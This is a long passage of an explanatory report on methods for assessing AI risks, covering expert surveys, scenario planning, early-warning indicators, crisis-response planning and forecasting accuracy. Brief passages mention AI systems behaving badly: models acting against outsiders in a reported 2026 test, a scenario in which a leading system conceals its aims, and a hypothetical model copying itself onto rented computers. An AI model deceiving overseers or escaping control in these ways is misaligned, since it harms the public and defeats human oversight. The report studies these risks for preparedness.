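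The researchers first estimated these factors for attackers without AI, from past cases and threat reports. They then estimated how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve hacking tasks of a given difficulty. They broke the chance of success into steps. Where an attacker needed every step, they multiplied the steps' probabilities, each conditional on the step before. Where either of two methods would work, they combined the probabilities as with the two routes to the water supply.

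The researchers asked 43 cybersecurity experts to supply figures for the ransomware model, and nine agreed. To reduce overconfidence, each expert gave a lowest and highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay within the range. The experts then discussed their reasons and estimated again. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability can't exceed 1. One expert estimated a factor at a third of its value without AI, and seems to have overlooked the starting figure.

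The researchers also had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five experts. Its probability estimates were close to the human ones, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. Because the factors are multiplied together, three that are each 70 per cent lower reduce the total by 97 per cent. In some cases, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the AI's.

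In seven of the nine risk models, the AI systems of late 2025 raised the estimated risk. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, which seems right when estimates from nine volunteers and one AI model can differ by a factor of ten. The risk models are more useful for finding where experts disagree. If they mostly disagree about how many new attackers AI will create, another hacking benchmark won't help much, but interviews with arrested criminals might.

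### Borrowing from nuclear engineering

Engineers have worked with such chains for half a century. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach, known as probabilistic risk assessment, to a 1975 study of reactor safety for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The study combined two kinds of diagram. A fault tree starts from the accident and works backward, for example from a melted core to the failure of both the cooling system and its backup. An event tree starts from an initial fault, such as a burst pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works. Engineers then fill in the failure rates of pumps and valves.

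The method assumes that people can list in advance most of the ways a system can fail. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, think this assumption fits AI poorly, because a general-purpose model does many kinds of tasks in settings its developers never see, and its mistakes can be hard to spot. The EU's code of practice still tells developers of the most powerful models to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but it doesn't define the term, and there is no consensus on what it means.

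Wisakanto and colleagues adapt the method in a workbook that assessors fill in. They go through a system's capabilities, its specialised knowledge and its means of acting on the world. For each item, they ask what harm would become possible if that item alone reached its highest plausible level. They trace a path from that level to the harm, then choose one band for the harm's severity and another for its likelihood. A band might span as much as a factor of ten. Aviation standards can require a catastrophic failure to be less likely than one in a billion per flight hour, but nobody has the data to make a comparable claim about an AI agent.

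Assessors also write down their evidence, their assumptions, and how much the result would change if an assumption were wrong. This record may be more useful than the bands. For example, if assessors discover that a new model can tell when it is being tested, they can look up every estimate that assumed it behaved normally in tests.

Under the procedure, team members who disagree compare their reasoning and then take the highest reasonable estimate. This protects against complacency but biases the results upward. A government should therefore not conclude that AI is the greater danger by comparing these results with neutral estimates for floods or epidemics.

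### Asking 272 experts three times

In an ordinary meeting of experts, the most senior or talkative person tends to sway the others. To prevent this, the Delphi method has experts answer separately and anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a large study of this kind, run from September to November 2025. Of the 272 AI experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds. The study covered 24 risks, from discrimination to cyberattacks. Experts estimated the severity of only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million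 deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide.

The experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", nobody takes additional measures against AI risks. In the other, governments and organisations make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The experts also judged who was most vulnerable to each risk (mostly users and the public) and who was most responsible for dealing with it (mostly governments and developers of general-purpose AI). In the business-as-usual scenario, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. The table gives the five risks with the highest average severity.

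| Risk | Probability of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With practical efforts |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

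The narrow intervals describe uncertainty about the average. They suggest that another group of similar experts would produce a similar average, but they don't show that the average is right. Individual experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. The study found consensus only about vulnerability and responsibility.

Experts can also agree because they share a mistake. People who worry about AI are more likely to study its risks and to accept an invitation to a survey about them. Researchers or their colleagues invited 826 experts to one such survey, and 163 completed it. Seeing the other answers, as experts do in a Delphi survey, may help them correct a misunderstanding, or may just draw everyone towards the middle. Delphi works best when participants know different things and have learned from past results how accurate their judgement is. Weather forecasters get such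 feedback every day, but nobody has yet had it for AI catastrophes.

The estimates also depend on how the question was worded. Experts may have had in mind either a $100 billion loss or a million deaths, which are very different disasters. If they added up losses over five years, a type of fraud that costs $20 billion a year would count as a catastrophe without any single large event. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments have produced far lower figures, between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent by 2030, but those figures are for disasters that kill some 800 million people.

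A reader also can't combine the 18 risks into one overall probability, because the study didn't ask whether they were independent or would occur together, and some of the categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon fits both of the first two rows. If the risks were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent. If they would all occur in the same circumstances, the chance would instead be that of the likeliest risk, which the study put at about 22 per cent.

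MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the research team's own summary, says that most established frameworks would consider a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe over five years intolerable. That is true of a measured 10 per cent, but the paper itself describes its figures as summaries of expert belief and warns that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk across the 10 per cent line. These figures are reasonable grounds for examining weapons before toxic content, for example, but are too weak to trigger a legal requirement by themselves.

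### What "likely" means

Analysts also have to communicate their estimates, and people can understand the same phrase to mean different probabilities. In 1951, American analysts reported that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, the deputy head of the office that wrote the report, had meant about 65 per cent, but he then discovered that colleagues who had agreed to the phrase had meant anything from 20 to 80 per cent. The United States and Britain now prescribe which words analysts should use for each range of probabilities.

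| British term | Range | American term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | Likely | 55–80% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |

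A 40 per cent chance is a "realistic possibility" on the British scale but "unlikely" on the American one, so it helps to include the number when allies share an assessment. The hypothetical attack on the water supply, at 10 per cent, is "highly unlikely" on the British scale. A minister could easily take that as permission to ignore it, even though most people would try to avoid a 10 per cent chance of serious harm.

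Likelihood also differs from confidence, which depends on how good the basis for an estimate is. An analyst might give a 10 per cent chance that ransomware hits a certain hospital, based on twenty years of records, and a 10 per cent chance of the attack on the water supply, based on four guesses. One new report would hardly change the hospital estimate, but it could triple the water supply estimate. A minister who knows this might fund more investigation of the threat to the water supply before buying new pumps.

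Analysts rate their confidence in an estimate separately from the likelihood, usually as high, moderate or low. Under American rules, they may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because a reader may take "high confidence that an attack is unlikely" and "low confidence that an attack is likely" as two points on one scale. Low confidence in a 10 per cent estimate means the true risk could be well above or below that figure.

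### Are probabilities of AI catastrophe any use?

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue that estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity are too unreliable to guide policy. A forecaster can justify a probability from past cases, as insurers do, or from a trusted theory, as with asteroid impacts. Human extinction by AI, they say, has neither similar past cases nor such a theory, so forecasters must rely on personal judgement, which differs enormously from person to person. In a 2022 tournament, participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but a quarter of the AI experts still put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters (people with top records in scored forecasting tournaments) put it close to zero.

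They also argue that a good record on other questions cannot show which forecaster to believe. They imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of everything but never gives a forecast below 1 per cent, even for one-in-a-million events. Such events are rare among ordinary questions, so the fault barely affects the forecaster's score. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to reveal the fault, even under the more sensitive of two standard scoring rules.

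That number depends on mixing rare events with ordinary ones. If the same forecaster gave 1 per cent to 500 independent rare events and none happened, the forecaster would fairly clearly be overestimating the risk, since at a true 1 per cent, at least one event would happen more than 99 times in 100. Testers could therefore catch gross exaggeration with a few hundred well-chosen questions. They still couldn't tell whether skill at judging rare floods or coups carries over to AI, so this part of the objection is weaker than it looks but still has some force.

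Narayanan and Kapoor's political argument is that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If officials want to ban the release of open models, they owe the people who would lose by it an explanation with reasons, and a probability alone is not enough. Narayanan and Kapoor do accept forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, provided the question is clear and matters in practice.

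Hickman, then working for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She points out that people who reject probabilities still make claims about the future, only in vaguer words. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is itself a judgement about probability. They also recommend policies that make sense across a range of possible estimates, and Hickman asks what range. Someone has to decide whether it goes up to 0.1 per cent or 10 per cent, and that decision needs justifying as much as any forecast does.

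She also values numbers because they show what would change people's minds. Suppose one person puts the risk of extinction at one in a million and another puts it at 10 per cent, and both consider an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. If the sceptic gives such an attack a 1 per cent chance, Bayes' rule allows the sceptic's estimate to rise by a factor of up to 100 if it happens. If the worried person gives it an 80 per cent chance, that person's estimate can rise to at most 12.5 per cent. Both then know that the attack would be important evidence to one of them and almost none to the other. But this works even if both original numbers are badly wrong, so it justifies using probabilities to argue with colleagues but doesn't give a minister a reason to act on them.

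Another reply, made in *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, is that even a 1 per cent chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive would justify urgent research and precautions. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which a large enough prize justifies any bet, however unlikely the win. The comparison seems unfair to modest precautions. A government can justify spending a little on research if it thinks the risk isn't negligible. One that wants to halt AI development has to show much more, because whether a halt would do more good than harm may depend on whether the risk is 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent.

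Baum (2020), in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, observes that decision-makers are often less interested in a risk analysis's numbers than in what they can learn from the rest of the analysis. Mapping the chain of events that could lead to a harm can draw attention to a step that has no safeguards, even if the probability estimates are poor.

The objection holds for human extinction and for a permanent loss of control over AI, but not for voice-cloning fraud or ransomware, where analysts have thousands of past cases and can check their estimates every year. An AI-assisted pandemic falls in between. Researchers can measure some of the factors, such as how much a model helps a novice in the laboratory, but they have to guess how many people want to start a pandemic, so an analyst can offer little more than a wide range with low confidence.

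In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that there was little evidence that could change anyone's beliefs about AI catastrophe. In the AI Security Institute's July 2026 test, models acted against real outsiders in ten of 122 runs, so analysts can now count something that was mostly speculation two years earlier. The count covers only the first steps towards a loss of control. Analysts can infer almost nothing from it about how often such an attack would grow into one that nobody could stop, and governments have to prepare for that without a usable probability.

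## How can analysts prepare for harms to which they cannot give a probability?

Analysts who cannot say how likely a harm is can still work out what responding to it would require. This is the practical side of strategic notice, the last of Omand's steps. Choosing which harms to work on is difficult because anyone can imagine more of them than a government could prepare for.

### The reasonable worst case

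Omand advises governments to plan for the reasonable worst case as well as the most likely one. In British risk planning, the reasonable worst case is the worst plausible form of a danger, excluding highly unlikely versions. For example, the most likely cyberattack on a hospital might shut down its computers for two days. A reasonable worst case might last three weeks and also affect every neighbouring hospital, because they all use the same supplier. A hospital that had planned only for the most likely attack would try to send its patients to those hospitals, which might be unable to take them. Preparing for a highly unlikely case, such as a year without working computers anywhere in the country, would use up money that could protect patients from many smaller disasters.

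Part of the original problem remains in the word "reasonable", because planners need some idea of what is unlikely before they can leave out highly unlikely versions. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues point out in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) that Britain's National Security Risk Assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away, as well as any with an assessed likelihood below one in 100,000 a year. A new AI danger can therefore be excluded because it seems too distant or because nobody can show that it is likely enough.

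Planners can also make the mistake of preparing for a disaster that is severe enough but of the wrong kind. Influenza was the pandemic at the top of Britain's risk register, and the plans did not allow for people without symptoms spreading the disease, as they did with COVID-19. A later review of the risk assessment recommended preparing for a wider range of scenarios.

### Building a set of futures

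The British Government Office for Science (GO-Science) built a range of scenarios for AI in 2023 with advice from more than 70 experts, a process described in its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025). The team first looked for critical uncertainties, which are factors that matter a great deal to the future of AI and are hard to predict. It listed 27 and sorted them into five groups: how capable AI becomes, who controls and can use it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how far countries cooperate. Developments that the experts felt fairly sure of, such as further improvement in frontier models, became part of the background to every scenario.

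For each of the five uncertainties, the team then described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. This gave 2⁵, or 32, combinations, which were too many to write up or use. The team therefore checked outcomes of different uncertainties against each other and rejected pairs that made no sense together. Each rejected pair removes up to eight combinations. For example, if experts decided that close global cooperation could not coexist with very unsafe AI, they could cross out all eight futures that contained both. Thirteen futures remained, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and interesting. They were not voting on likelihood, so it would be a mistake to give each future a one-in-five chance.

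Finally, the team wrote a narrative for each scenario, explaining how the world gets there from the present. The narratives leave out anything the British government might do, so that officials can add a policy and ask what difference it would make. This omission also makes the scenarios gloomier. The 2023 set contained no largely favourable scenario, and a reader who missed the explanation could easily take that as the experts' forecast.

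GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026) updated the set. It treats job loss as a sixth uncertainty and scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on all six. The scores cover the range of plausible outcomes for 2030, so even a 1 for capability means AI much more capable than the systems of early 2026.

| Scenario | Capability | Breadth of access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
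| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

To use the scenarios, officials ask how a policy would fare in each one. Suppose a health department plans to rely on AI companies to test their own models before release. This might work in Transformation Economy, where two American companies supply most users. It would fail in Open Frontier, where developers in many countries release models that anyone can alter. In Take-Off, the leading system conceals its aims so well that fixes only appear to work, so a good test result would mean little. But hospitals that could run on paper records for three weeks would be better off in all five scenarios.

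Britain's Department of Health and Social Care has adapted the scenarios, keeping only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It reasoned that the question for the health service is how to use advanced AI, not whether it will exist. That assumption is reasonable, but it means the department can't use the exercise to test its plans against a slowdown in AI progress.

### Which future looks closest in December 2026?

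The scenarios describe 2030, so comparing them with the present can show only the direction of change. The two scenarios with slow AI progress already look too pessimistic about capability. In both, AI still struggles to produce new insights in 2030 and cannot make scientific breakthroughs on its own. OpenAI's unreleased model had already solved or made progress on hundreds of mathematics problems by October 2026. AI may not advance as quickly in other sciences, because answers in mathematics are unusually easy to check, which helps developers train models.

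In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI can do most of what a remote worker does. The best model now matches professionals on 41 per cent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, with more than three years to go. Take-Off depends on AI speeding up AI research, and by August Claude models were doing most of the work in about a quarter of Anthropic's research tasks. Models' reasoning is also becoming harder to monitor, as in Take-Off. But there is no public evidence for the most alarming part of that scenario, in which the leading system has secretly acquired its own goals and controls critical systems.

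Access to AI models today looks most like the Open Frontier scenario. The best open-weight model is about three months behind the best closed one, compared with around 18 months in the Transformation Economy scenario. In the Take-Off scenario, the notable developers have stopped releasing open weights.

As of December 2026, AI therefore seems to be heading for a combination of high capability, wide access and poor security, which none of the five current scenarios contains. The 2023 set included it in a scenario called Unpredictable Advanced AI, which scored 5 for capability, 5 for access and 1 for safety. That scenario described serious harm from the misuse of powerful open models and from accidents with them. In the update, GO-Science merged it into Take-Off because the two overlapped, but left out the open models. GO-Science does say that the real future will mix elements of several scenarios,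 so a careful team could put the combination back. A team that used the five as they stand might never consider how to cope with a dangerous model that can't be recalled once people have downloaded it.

### Artificial canaries

Officials who have a set of possible futures also need to know which early signs to watch for. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposed a method for choosing these signs, which it called canaries after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air. A canary is a kind of indicator, meaning an observable sign, chosen in advance, that a feared development has become more or less likely.

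The method starts with an event that people want to be warned about. Experts list the milestones that would have to come before it. Cremer and Whittlestone recommend asking people only about what they know from their own work. To find out what limits the manipulation of voters, for example, one might ask those who run online political campaigns what stops them from persuading more people. The experts then draw a causal map, with an arrow from one milestone to another wherever progress on the first would allow progress on the second. A milestone is a canary if many arrows lead out of it or if it is a bottleneck, meaning there is no other route to something important.

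Here is a small, invented map for an AI system that could run a romance fraud from first message to last payment without human help.

| Milestone | What it directly helps to make possible |
|---|---|
| Remembering months of conversation | Keeping up a false identity; answering a victim's doubts; handling many victims at once |
| Keeping up a false identity | Winning a stranger's trust |
| Answering a victim's doubts | Winning a stranger's trust |
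| Winning a stranger's trust | Fully automated fraud |
| Handling many victims at once | Fully automated fraud |
| Moving money without human help | Fully automated fraud |

Memory is a canary because three other milestones depend on it directly. Moving money has only one arrow, but it is a bottleneck because the system can't complete the fraud without it. A bank has reason to watch both, but they would give it different amounts of lead time. Memory would probably improve while other obstacles remained. If the ability to move money came last, the frauds could start the same week. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that their method assumes some delay between a canary and what follows, and they leave adding timescales to the maps for later work.

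The map can also mislead analysts if its arrows show the wrong prerequisites. An analyst who assumed that a model would need a new kind of built-in memory to sustain a conversation for months would have watched for the wrong development, because current models can often use written summaries of their work instead.

Cremer and Whittlestone tried the method on a much larger question, the arrival of AI that performs as well as an average adult on the mental abilities needed for paid work. They took their milestones from interviews with 25 experts but drew the arrows themselves, as an illustration. Their three candidate canaries were flexible memory, the ability to break what a system perceives into separate and reusable parts, and the ability to reason about things it cannot see, such as other people's intentions. Five years later, it is hard to say whether AI has these abilities. Models now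 break into simulated company networks over many hours, which must take some kind of memory, but two researchers could easily disagree about whether it is "flexible". A canary needs a test, written in advance, that would settle such a disagreement.

Cremer and Whittlestone would set a low threshold for calling something a canary and accept some false alarms, because missing a major development could be harmful. A low threshold makes sense if the response is to follow a research field more closely, or to hold a public debate while people can still influence the technology, which is what they mainly hope for, but it makes less sense if the response is to restrict the research. They also warn that a good map of the obstacles to advanced AI could help developers get past them.

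### Starting from the response

Mengesha and colleagues begin with what a government would have to do in a crisis, as defence and emergency planners already do for other dangers. They use "capability" to mean something a government must be able to do, not something an AI model can do. Suppose that an unreleased model copies itself onto rented computers. Even without knowing how likely this is, officials can ask who would notice, which agency would take charge, and whether anyone has the legal power to make the owner switch the computers off.

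The researchers first built a library of scenarios covering four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each kind they chose three either-or questions. For cyberattacks, the questions were whether anyone intended the harm, whether access to the AI system was concentrated or widespread, and whether a human approved the decisive action. The answers can combine in eight ways, and the researchers looked for scenarios to fit these combinations. When several scenarios fit, they preferred the more severe. They used this method to make the library's bias visible. In an earlier American set, for example, 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios concerned terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards terrorism.

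They then listed 65 capabilities, each made up of an action and a target, such as containing an AI system already in use. For each pair of capability and scenario, a rater answers yes or no to whether the capability would be useful, whether a competent government could manage it in time without special preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. The rater also scores the capability's effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3. The 28 scenarios and 65 capabilities make 1,820 pairs, which require up to 9,100 judgements from each rater. The team had time for only 13 of the 65 capabilities, and no capability received more than two ratings.

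The researchers judged that all but one of the 13 capabilities generally need preparation before the crisis. Existing institutions could improvise part of the response to a biological attack or a cyberattack, but were less ready for a loss of control or a concentration of power. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitutes, so a government with 11 might do little better than one with none.

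Mengesha and colleagues turned the ratings into priorities by applying five rules that a government might adopt. One rule favours capabilities that help without serious side effects, and another favours those with no substitute in the worst cases. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules. They suggest that, if this holds up in a larger study, a government could start work before agreeing on how much risk to accept.

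The agreement between the rules is weaker evidence than it appears, because four of the five count a capability if its effectiveness is at least 2 and so partly measure the same thing. The fifth counts only capabilities rated 3, meaning that they change the course of the crisis, and it produces a different order. Under that rule, containing AI systems already in use ranks first, qualifying in 32 per cent of scenarios, while mobilising institutions qualifies in only 4 per cent. A government would still have to decide whether it wanted measures that often help a little or measures that occasionally change the course of a crisis.

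The researchers say they consider their rankings tentative, and the method does not show when a government should spend the money. Their most practical advice, which hardly depends on the ratings, is that governments should choose a lead agency for each kind of crisis now and check whether it already has working contacts with AI companies and foreign regulators. This costs little and would be useful in a crisis that nobody had thought to include in the library.

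### Asking underwriters to price a story

A finance minister who has to choose between AI defences and flood defences will still want a number. *Dark Speculation* proposes pairing people who write detailed stories of catastrophes with insurance underwriters, who estimate risks for a living, to produce one. The idea builds on a US government programme that asks insurers to estimate what they would lose in an imaginary terrorist attack. One request described a radioactive bomb in Atlanta and the area it would contaminate. No such attack has happened, but an insurer can find out which buildings and workers it covers there.

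For AI, an agency would write a story of this kind and send it to a group of underwriters. They would estimate how likely the event was in a given period and how much damage it would do, and would also update their estimates for real events as these occurred. The agency would combine the results, publish them with the story, and write another. Each round turns a possible disaster that nobody had thought of into one that somebody has imagined and assessed. The paper aims to overcome what the writer Nassim Taleb called the Lucretius problem, the habit of assuming that nothing can be worse than the worst thing that has already happened.

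In its simplest form, the calculation adds up the expected losses from each kind of event:

expected yearly loss = sum of (expected number of events per year × average loss per event)

Suppose the only AI disasters on record happen once every ten years and cost $100 million each, for an expected loss of $10 million a year. Scenario writers then describe a failure of the payments system that would cost $20 billion, and underwriters give it a 1 in 200 chance each year. That adds $100 million a year, which brings the expected loss to $110 million, 11 times the estimate based on the record alone. If the underwriters had said 1 in 2,000, the total would have been $20 million. Almost all of the $110 million estimate depends on a probability for which there are still no data.

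The Atlanta request avoided this difficulty because it was mainly about losses, which insurers could work out from their own records. Adding up stories raises another problem. A bomb on one street corner on one morning is extremely unlikely, but a government needs to know the chance of any attack of that sort. Somebody has to decide how many similar attacks each story represents, and the total depends heavily on that decision.

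*Dark Speculation* uses a mathematical model to argue for keeping the writers and the underwriters independent. This seems wise, since people who have spent a month on a story are poor judges of whether it will come true. It also predicts that the process will reduce exaggerated fears, because a frightening but implausible story would get a low probability. This could work even if the numbers are rough, since a story should lose some of its influence on ministers if the underwriters can't find a believable path from one step to the next.

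### Language models as foresight participants

Writing and checking many stories takes experts a long time, so some researchers have tried giving AI part of the work. Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, had language models take part in a brainstorming exercise called the Futures Wheel. Participants start with a new product and ask what would happen next, then ask the same question about each answer. In the third round, they look for systemic consequences, meaning large effects that spread through society.

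The study covered four products: a chatbot companion, an AI toy, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an imagined app for arranging assisted dying. For each one, six copies of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, worked separately. The researchers gave the copies different attitudes, from alarmed to enthusiastic, because more than 90 per cent of the final consequences in an early trial had been negative. They ran the exercise 30 times for each product. A typical run produced between 86 and 110 consequences, and between 27 and 47 distinct risks remained after the models removed benefits and duplicates.

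For comparison, 42 experts and 42 laypeople did the same exercise, some of them with AI help. Other experts then rated the risks without knowing whether they came from people or models. They judged 93 per cent of the models' risks to be systemic. For people working without AI, the share was usually half or less. People with AI help produced longer lists, but the share of systemic risks was much smaller than in the models' lists. But the raters thought the human experts' risks were more likely to happen.

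The models' advantage comes partly from their prompts, which told them to produce systemic consequences and defined the term. A risk can also count as systemic but be too sweeping to be of much use. For example, the models listed widespread social unrest as a risk of chatbot companions. Seven senior specialists also reviewed the risks and judged about three quarters of them to be systemic. They set others aside because they were vague or would apply to any AI product.

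The specialists also added 19 risks that the models had missed. One concerned what would happen if a child told the toy that somebody was hurting them, and whether the school or the police would find out. A toy company could act on that concern immediately, unlike a warning about social unrest. Fröhling and colleagues conclude that models should broaden the search and people should judge the results. That seems right, provided that sorting through the models' ideas leaves people time to develop their own.

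### Does speculation do harm?

Some critics think this kind of work does more harm than good. They argue that talk of AI ending civilisation helps the companies that sell AI by making their products sound more powerful than they are. They also say it takes money and attention away from people whom AI is already hurting, such as victims of fraud or biased decisions. In the British scenario work, GO-Science reported that many experts thought existential risks very unlikely and wanted more focus on current ones. Members of the public who discussed the scenarios found the risks easier to imagine than the benefits, so scenario exercises may lean towards fear from the start.

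An essay on anticipatory ethics from Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute replies to this charge. The case for looking ahead rests largely on Collingridge's dilemma. People harmed while officials wait for proof will be present victims too, and nobody will have thought about them in time. Cremer and Whittlestone accept that a wrong map could waste resources or distract from more important problems. But they argue that the realistic alternative is unstructured guesses by individual experts, which are likely to be wrong more often. Refusing to speculate also leaves the companies' usually bold predictions unchallenged.

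Both sides have a point, because the value of speculation depends on what people do with it. A scenario that leads a hospital to practise working without computers will also help it cope with today's ransomware, but one that leads a government to spend its whole AI budget on preventing a robot uprising leaves no money in that budget to help fraud victims. Specific speculation is also easier to defend against the charge of hype. Vague predictions of superintelligence are mostly free advertising for AI companies, whereas an analyst who names the steps that lead to a harm gives sceptics specific claims to dispute.

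A more serious objection is that there is very little evidence that scenario work improves decisions. GO-Science reports that departments across the British government have used its scenarios and that the scenarios are in regular demand, but this shows only that officials like them. The health department describes how it adapted and checked its scenarios but doesn't name a policy that changed as a result. Cremer and Whittlestone say that only trials can reveal how accurate their method is. Fröhling and colleagues measured what experts thought of the risks, but not whether readers of the list made better choices.

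A proper test would not be especially hard to run. A government could randomly assign half of a group of similar planning teams to use the scenarios, while the other half spent the same time planning in their usual way. All the teams would then face the same surprise in an exercise, and judges who did not know which teams had used the scenarios would score the responses. Without such results, scenarios are a reasonable way to find cheap measures that would help in many futures, but a weak basis for expensive measures that would help in only one.

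## How accurate are intelligence analysts, skilled forecasters and AI forecasters?

Hardly anyone has tested whether scenarios improve decisions, but researchers have scored forecasts for decades, because a written probability can later be compared with what happened. A small group of people have shown skill at forecasting the next few months, and since 2026 AI systems have too. Researchers have scored far fewer forecasts about years ahead, and most of those scores are poor.

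### Scoring a forecast

A single forecast is hard to judge. If an analyst gives a candidate a 70 per cent chance of winning and the candidate loses, the analyst may have judged badly or been unlucky. Luck matters less over many forecasts, so two separate skills can be measured. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated analyst gives each of many events a 70 per cent chance, about 70 per cent of them happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

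The Brier score, the usual measure of accuracy, reflects both skills. It counts an outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Here is an example with two invented forecasters and three events.

| Event | Happened? | Anna's forecast | Anna's squared error | Ben's forecast | Ben's squared error |
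|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government falls | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 60% | 0.16 |
| The ceasefire collapses | No | 80% | 0.64 | 50% | 0.25 |
| The port closes | No | 10% | 0.01 | 40% | 0.16 |
| Brier score | | | 0.22 | | 0.19 |

Anna was much closer than Ben on two of the three events but has the worse score, because squaring makes one large error count for more than several modest ones. Squaring also discourages exaggeration, because a forecaster who believes the chance of an event is 60 per cent can expect the best score by saying 60 per cent. Three events are far too few to show who is the better forecaster. If the ceasefire had collapsed, Anna would have scored 0.02 and Ben would still have scored 0.19.

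Over a large number of forecasts, the score can be split into parts:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + b(1 − b)

Here b is the base rate, the share of the forecast events that happened. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often the events given that probability happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the base rate. The last term depends only on the events, so a forecaster can't change it. It is small when the events are rare, so it's easy to score well on them.

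For warning, the most important skill is discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to cases where the event happens than to cases where it doesn't. When events are rare, the Brier score hardly reflects this skill. Suppose an analyst judges 1,000 times whether a country will have a coup in the next year, and coups follow in 20 cases. If the analyst says 2 per cent every time, the forecasts are perfectly calibrated and their Brier score is 0.0196, which looks excellent because a perfect score is 0. But a minister learns nothing from them about which countries are at greater risk, because Norway gets the same number as Sudan. A second analyst gives 30 per cent to 50 of the cases, 15 of which end in coups, and about 0.5 per cent to the other 950, five of which do. These forecasts are just as well calibrated and narrow the search for three quarters of the coups to 50 cases, yet the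 Brier score improves only to 0.0155.

### Experts and superforecasters

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected experts disagreed fundamentally about where the Cold War was heading, so he began collecting forecasts he could check. By 2003 he had more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 experts. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) reports that the experts did barely better than random guessing. They were also no more accurate on their own subject than on others.

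*Judging political judgment* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2014) notes that the results were worst for long-term forecasts, often of five years or more, and among experts who had strong theories and did not feel accountable for their judgements.

A US intelligence research agency, IARPA, then paid for forecasting tournaments from 2011 to 2015. The questions were precise enough for judges to settle, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. It randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in groups, and gave some an hour's training in base rates, common biases and extending trends. At the end of each year it called the top 2 per cent of its forecasters "superforecasters". They generally stayed ahead in later years, so their success was not just luck.

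Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, analysed 888,328 of the project's forecasts, made by 1,832 people on 380 questions. Untrained people working alone had an average Brier score of 0.189, trained groups 0.136 and superforecasters 0.093. Because the project assigned training and teamwork at random, they probably account for most of the difference between the first two scores, and a government could copy both cheaply.

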